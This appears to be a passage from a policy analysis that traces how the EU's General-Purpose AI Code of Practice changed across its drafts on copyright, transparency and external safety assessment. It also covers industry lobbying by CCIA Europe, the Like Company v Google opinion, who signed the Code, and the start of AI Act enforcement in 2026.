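COMMUNIA's *3rd draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) called the draft "a mixed bag". COMMUNIA welcomed the new rules on access and outputs but criticised the weaker transparency and the lower standard of effort for opt-outs other than robots.txt, a file that was never designed for opting out of text and data mining. The chairs had answered that they could require full compliance only with signals based on an international standard, and COMMUNIA replied that neither the Directive nor the Act contains such a condition. It also criticised the opt-out measures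 for covering only web crawling. The final text partly met the objection on the standard of effort but widened the gap on data from other sources.

COMMUNIA said the transparency rules were weaker because the Code could include only what providers were willing to sign. That is plausible, but it doesn't explain why several rules became stricter between March and July.

In a statement on 10 July 2025, the day the final Code appeared, CCIA Europe said that the copyright section "has worsened, with new disproportionate measures outside the Act's remit". De Champris cited as examples complaint handling, specific requirements for search engines, and "vague processes for developing new opt-out mechanisms".

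The rules on complaints and opt-outs had become more demanding since the third draft, as he said. But the complaint mechanism he called new had been a firm commitment for most providers since December 2024. It is also within the Act's remit, because it serves the duty to respect opt-outs.

The search engine clause is the weakest example of a new requirement. It is meant to stop a website that opts out of AI training from disappearing from search results, which is a serious threat to a newspaper if the same company runs both the search engine and the model. The clause appeared in all four versions, so it was not new in the final chapter, and only the first version made it binding. The final chapter merely encourages signatories to avoid directly harming how their search engines index the site.

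The complaint about opt-out processes is better founded. A signatory promises in advance to obey protocols that rightsholders and AI companies will have "generally agreed", but the chapter doesn't specify who decides when agreement exists or how many objections would defeat it. This leaves a company planning its crawlers unsure what it will have to obey. That uncertainty doesn't put the rule outside the Act, though, because Article 53(1)(c) requires providers to identify opt-outs with state-of-the-art technologies, which will change.

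### The first generative AI case at the Court of Justice

The Commission has had little time to test the chapter through enforcement. Its powers to demand information, gain access to models or order recalls were due to start only on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The most important legal development of 2026 came from a private lawsuit.

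Like Company, a Hungarian operator of news websites, sued Google over the Gemini chatbot's use of its articles. A Budapest court asked the Court of Justice whether training a language model on such articles is a reproduction and, if so, whether the mining exception permits it. It also asked whether the chatbot's answers can infringe publishers' rights. Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit on unauthorised use of press publications in AI chatbot outputs* records a hearing on 10 March 2026 and an opinion on 3 November from Advocate General Maciej Szpunar. The opinion advises the judges but does not bind them, and they have not yet ruled.

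Szpunar advised the Court not to answer the questions on training. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), he reasoned that there was no evidence that Google had trained Gemini on Like Company's articles, and that training is not an "online use" of press publications, the only kind of use that the publishers' right covers. He still discussed the issue at length. *Чатботи зі штучним інтелектом можуть порушувати права видавців преси* (2026), a report in the Ukrainian legal newspaper Закон і Бізнес, explains that in his view the mining exception generally permits training on protected works.

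If the Court adopts that view, the Code's copyright chapter will have a sound legal basis. Its main rules assume that providers may mine works unless rightsholders opt out, an assumption the Society of Audiovisual Authors disputed in the consultation. But the Court may follow Szpunar's advice and leave training, including training outside the EU, for another case. He addressed both issues among the hypothetical questions and warned that some of his views on those matters were provisional (Szpunar, 2026, in *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited*).

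Szpunar's advice on the chatbot's answers is more immediately relevant. Gemini can fetch news articles from the web when a user asks a question. Szpunar thinks this may infringe publishers' rights, depending partly on whether the chatbot got around a paywall or a technical block on scraping, and partly on whether its answer recognisably reproduces the article's wording or only reports the facts. The provider is responsible if such use is part of its business model or if it failed to take suitable steps to prevent it.

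That supports the experts' decision to include outputs, because it treats preventing infringing answers as part of a company's responsibility under copyright law. It also shows a limit of the copyright chapter. The Code's crawling rules apply to data that providers gather for mining and training, and its technical safeguards apply to outputs that reproduce training content. Neither covers an article that a chatbot fetches to answer a user's question as it is asked. A signatory could therefore follow the whole chapter and still infringe a newspaper's rights through this increasingly common use.

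## How did the drafts treat transparency and external assessment, and who signed?

CCIA Europe got more of what it wanted on transparency than on copyright. The experts limited how authorities could obtain a provider's documentation, and by the final version they required companies to publish much less about the risks of their most capable models. They kept external assessment in every version but added exceptions. Most of the large American developers then signed, including Amazon and Google, both CCIA Europe members.

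| Rule | First draft, November 2024 | Second draft, December 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final chapters, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documenting the model | General list of items | Longer, more specific list | Model Documentation Form | Information in the Form, but any format |
| Requests from authorities | No conditions in the Code | No conditions in the Code | Through the AI Office, with legal basis and purpose | Through the AI Office, with legal basis and purpose |
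| Trade secrets | No separate clause | Reference to the Act's protections | Confidentiality and cybersecurity duties for recipients | Confidentiality and cybersecurity duties for recipients |
| Publishing the documentation | Encouraged | Encouraged | Encouraged | Encouraged |
| External assessment before release | "Sufficient" expert testing | Required for some risks | Still required | Required, with two exceptions |

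### Documentation for authorities and downstream companies

In the first draft, which the European Commission published, the experts combined the Act's two documentation duties in one table, with ticks showing who would receive each item. For example, authorities could ask for the number and types of layers in a model, while both groups of recipients would learn what fraction of the training data came from each source.

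The list in the European Commission's second draft was far more specific. Authorities could ask which firms had managed the people who labelled the data, how many people had done the work and where, which AI models had generated synthetic data, and who owned the computers used for training. The breakdown of data by source no longer went to downstream companies, only to authorities. The experts also added a clause that applied the Act's protections for trade secrets and confidential information to whatever a provider disclosed.

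In the third draft, Oliver and colleagues replaced the list with the Model Documentation Form. They also dropped the questions about the names of labelling firms and the location of the computers. A provider fills in the Form with facts such as the model's release date, licence, training methods and energy use. Crosses in three columns show whether each answer is for the AI Office, national authorities or downstream companies. Many answers have a suggested length, such as 20 words for the general description of a model's architecture.

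The third draft also changed how authorities obtain the information. Suppose a Spanish authority wants to check a recruitment tool that a Spanish company built on an American model. Under the first two drafts, the authority could have asked the American provider for its documentation. Since the third draft, the AI Office has had to make the request, state its legal basis and purpose, and ask only for what is strictly necessary at the time. The recipients must keep the information confidential and protect it with adequate cybersecurity.

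The final *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter* (Oliver and Bommasani, 2025) kept these rules and relaxed a few others. Signatories must record all the information listed in the Form but need not use the Form itself. They give a model's exact size only to the AI Office, while national authorities and downstream companies see a range, such as 100 to 500 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). One rule became stricter. If a downstream company needs additional information to understand the model or comply with the Act, the provider normally has 14 days to supply it, whereas the third draft only required providers to do so in "a timely manner".

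Some of these safeguards repeat the Act, which already required confidentiality and, in Article 78, limited authorities to strictly necessary data. Providers gain more from dealing with one office in Brussels instead of authorities in 27 countries. The Form also seems unlikely to endanger trade secrets, since a competitor would learn little from a 20-word description of an architecture. Providers of models with systemic risk must also prepare a detailed description, but only the AI Office can ask for it.

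### The summary of training content

The training-content summary is the only duty in Article 53(1) that requires a provider to publish anything, and the Act assigns its template to the AI Office, not the experts. When the third draft appeared, the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025) described this work as proceeding "in parallel and independently from the Code". A Commission timeline included talks with member states and the European Parliament before adoption in the second quarter of 2025.

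The Commission missed that target and published the template on 24 July 2025, two weeks after the Code. Providers must describe their data by type of source, such as web crawling, licensed datasets and user data. They must also name the top 10% of the domains they scraped, by amount of content taken, with a lower requirement for small companies. This is close to what COMMUNIA had requested in the consultation. The list will probably include a large newspaper's website but not an illustrator's small personal site.

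This arrangement was bad for CCIA Europe because the template binds all providers, so they could not bargain over it by withholding their signatures from the Code. The template also governs the disclosure that matters most to the association's members, because that disclosure is public. The AI Office still had to take account of trade secrets under recital 107, and the 10% limit leaves most scraped domains unnamed, but that protection came from the Act rather than from anything the association won in the Code.

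### Publishing reports on systemic risk

The first draft also required providers of the most capable models to publish their safety framework, which sets out how a company manages systemic risk, and a report on each model. They could remove information if publishing it would substantially increase systemic risk, or if it would reveal sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit".

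Providers objected that publishing the model reports was too burdensome and went beyond the Act, as CCIA Europe had argued more generally. In response, the experts allowed companies to publish a model card or system card instead, which many developers already did when releasing new models. The experts also presented the right to remove commercial information as a concession, although the first draft had included it in almost the same words.

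The final safety chapter, in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), requires much less. Signatories publish only summaries, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks. They may remove sensitive commercial information without weighing it against the benefit to society. They need not publish a summary of the report for a model that is at least as safe as a comparable one that meets the chapter's criteria.

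The industry had a reasonable legal case against mandatory publication, because Article 55 requires providers to assess and reduce risks but not to publish their findings. The drawback is that outside researchers now depend on each company to judge whether publication is necessary, and a company with embarrassing test results has an obvious reason to decide that it isn't.

### External assessment

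In the first draft, the experts asked for "sufficient independent expert testing" before a provider released a model with systemic risk, and for independent researchers to have access after release. They left the main questions open, including when outside testing was appropriate and who was qualified to do it.

Providers replied that there were still few qualified assessors, and that requiring external assessment could be onerous and unnecessary and might turn into a system of official approval before release. Other respondents wanted stricter rules. The experts responded by setting conditions in the second draft.

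Suppose a company has developed a model that finds security holes in software better than any model on the EU market. The company can't show that the model adds no risk, so it must have outside assessors examine that risk before release. If it searches in good faith and finds nobody qualified, it may rely on its own staff and explain why in its report to the AI Office. If the assessors advise against release, the company may release the model anyway and record its disagreement. It would also need outside help with a less novel model if its own staff lacked the expertise.

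The second draft fell well short of an approval system and did not quite require an audit. It let a company's own staff check whether the company was following its safety framework, and it listed an external auditor's positive verdict only among the "potential" performance indicators. Oliver and colleagues removed all such indicators from the third draft.

The third draft kept the requirement for outside assessment. techUK (2025), a British technology trade association, listed it among the draft's important points. DOT Europe complained that mandatory assessment both before and after release "unfortunately remains", according to Kroet's *Industry flags 'serious concerns' with latest draft of EU AI code of practice*.

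The final chapter has two exceptions, which the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarises. A signatory doesn't need an external evaluator if it has already shown that its model is about as safe as another, or if it can't secure a qualified evaluator after reasonable efforts. The company in the example would still need one for its new model, but probably not for a cheaper version with the same abilities and safeguards.

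The final text is stricter about who counts as independent. The second draft required "sufficient levels of independence", while the final definition excludes anyone who depends on the signatory financially, operationally or through its management. Evaluators must also get adequate access, which can include the model's internal workings and a version with few safety restrictions. The chapter doesn't specify how much access is adequate in a particular case, so companies and evaluators will have to negotiate it.

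The experts therefore kept the external assessment requirement that CCIA Europe had opposed, but narrowed its scope. This fits recital 114, because they specified when internal testing is enough. But frontier developers will rarely qualify for the first exception, since each of their main releases is meant to be more capable than the last. Outside assessment is close to a standing requirement for them, so the association's objection was not frivolous.

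### The statements of December and March

CCIA Europe responded to the second draft on the day it appeared, 19 December 2024. Its statement, *EU's GPAI Code* (2024), accused the drafters of reviving two ideas that legislators had explicitly rejected: mandatory third-party assessment and different treatment of smaller and larger developers. The statement cites no amendment or vote to show that legislators rejected them. Neither idea was new in the second draft, and the experts had just narrowed the one on third-party assessment. The complaint about company size is also odd, given Padova and Thess's worry that a detailed Code would ignore the differences between companies.

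De Champris added that the draft would endanger trade secrets and "directly threaten the safety and security of AI models". He had some reason to worry about trade secrets, because the list of items for authorities had grown longer. But the same draft was the first to include a clause protecting them, and it let companies withhold details of safety measures if publishing them would make the measures less effective. He gave no example of a requirement that would make a model less secure.

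The complaint about haste was much stronger. CCIA Europe said that stakeholders had only ten days to review the first draft. The period ran for two weeks, from 14 to 28 November, which is ten working days. The experts then had three weeks to deal with 354 responses. They admitted in the second draft that time had been short, and warned that some passages might be unchanged only because nobody had got to them yet. Respondents had almost four weeks to review the second draft, though these included Christmas and New Year.

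In March 2025, de Champris told Kroet that the third draft had made "limited progress" but that "serious issues remain", again naming copyright, transparency, trade secrets and burdensome external assessments. His criticism on transparency understated the changes, which included the new limits on requests from authorities. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, a position paper in the German parliament's lobby register, welcomed the "stronger alignment of the Transparency Section with the AI Act" but objected that other provisions still went beyond the law.

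Civil society groups thought the experts had conceded too much. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), which took part in the drafting, complained that providers had to disclose only their contact details and that meaningful information about data, models and governance was optional. It wanted the experts to replace "signatories are encouraged" with "signatories commit to".

CAIDP was right that the transparency section required companies to publish only contact details. But the earlier drafts had also only encouraged publication, and providers still had to record the information and hand it over on request. The Act doesn't require providers to publish this documentation, so a commitment to publish all of it would have been the kind of new duty that CCIA Europe opposed. CAIDP's criticism applies better to the final safety chapter, where the experts dropped a publication requirement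 they had originally included.

CAIDP also objected that the third draft made it optional to assess risks to fundamental rights, such as discrimination and loss of privacy. The Centre for Democracy & Technology Europe made the same complaint to Kroet. The objection is serious because the Act's definition of systemic risk expressly includes effects on fundamental rights.

### Who signed

In its December statement, CCIA Europe warned that developers' adherence to the Code was "seriously at risk without major improvements in the next draft". Twenty-six companies signed at first, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. *General-Purpose AI Code Of Practice (Working Groups 2, 3)*, a chronology of the drafting, records that Meta refused to sign. xAI, which develops the Grok models, signed only the safety chapter.

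The list has since become shorter. In September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, plus xAI for the safety chapter. New names included the German image-model developer Black Forest Labs. The page does not explain the departures, and it notes that some signatures may take time to appear, so the lower number is weak evidence of dissatisfaction. Meta was still missing, as were Apple and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba.

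CCIA Europe's warning can be read as conditional, and the experts may have improved the transparency section enough to win signatures. But the association saw only limited progress in March and thought the copyright section had become worse by July, and Amazon and Google still signed. Evidently the two companies' objections mattered less to them than the legal certainty and lighter scrutiny that came with signing.

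Two well-known holdouts, Meta and xAI, give the warning some support. Meta's refusal left one of the largest developers outside the Code. xAI accepted the chapter with external assessment but rejected the chapters on transparency and copyright, so it now has to show by other means that it meets the Act's duties on both subjects. Its choice is more informative than Meta's because it may indicate that external assessment was less of an obstacle to signing than CCIA Europe suggested.

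### The 2026 response and the start of enforcement

In 2026, the dispute moved from what providers must do to how the Commission may check it. In April, CCIA Europe responded to a consultation on a draft regulation about model evaluations and fines. This response is public, unlike its 2024 filing. CCIA Europe's *Consultation on detailed arrangements on GPAI model evaluations and proceedings* (2026) repeats the two main arguments from 2024, that the text exceeds the AI Act and that it endangers trade secrets, but supports them with much more legal detail.

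CCIA Europe objected, for example, to a clause letting the Commission order interim measures against a model's provider. In its view, the Act allows such measures only for AI systems, the finished products built on models. An implementing regulation can't add to the powers in the Act, so if CCIA Europe is right, the clause must be removed.

CCIA Europe's trade-secret argument is also stronger than before, because the draft regulation concerns access to source code and model weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves), not short answers on a form. CCIA Europe wanted the Commission to seek such access only as a last resort and to prefer APIs, the interfaces through which software normally communicates with a model. But it overstated its case. It quoted Article 92(3) of the Act as allowing access through APIs "or further appropriate technical means and tools", and left out the next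 words, "including source code". It also questioned the appointment of evaluators from the Act's scientific panel, which Article 92(2) expressly permits.

CCIA Europe's best objection, which was new, was to a provision in the draft that would let the Commission require a provider to switch off the logs that record access to its model. An evaluator might want this to hide its tests from the provider. But logs also help to detect intruders, and providers need them to meet the Act's cybersecurity duty. CCIA Europe proposed controlled testing environments that would keep the logs and still protect the evaluation, which seems sensible.

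Other requests concerned fair procedure. The association wanted at least four weeks, instead of 14 days, to answer the Commission's preliminary findings, a right to object to an expert with ties to a competitor, and binding security requirements for every expert. These are ordinary safeguards in a process that can end in a large fine, and the case for them doesn't depend on the broader claim that the Commission was exceeding the Act.

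Enforcement began on 2 August 2026 (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026). Legislators had postponed the rules for many high-risk AI systems to December 2027 or later, but Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reported that the AI Office would enforce the duties on documentation, copyright policies, training summaries and systemic risk. Days earlier, OpenAI had explained how its safety and transparency work followed the Code (Daws, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*, 2026).

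The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to providers on 24 August. Each was titled "Simple request for information", though Mätzler thought they were less simple than the title suggested, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By October the Commission faced criticism over the pace and resources of its enforcement, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*. In November it questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. Both companies faced these questions despite having signed the full Code.
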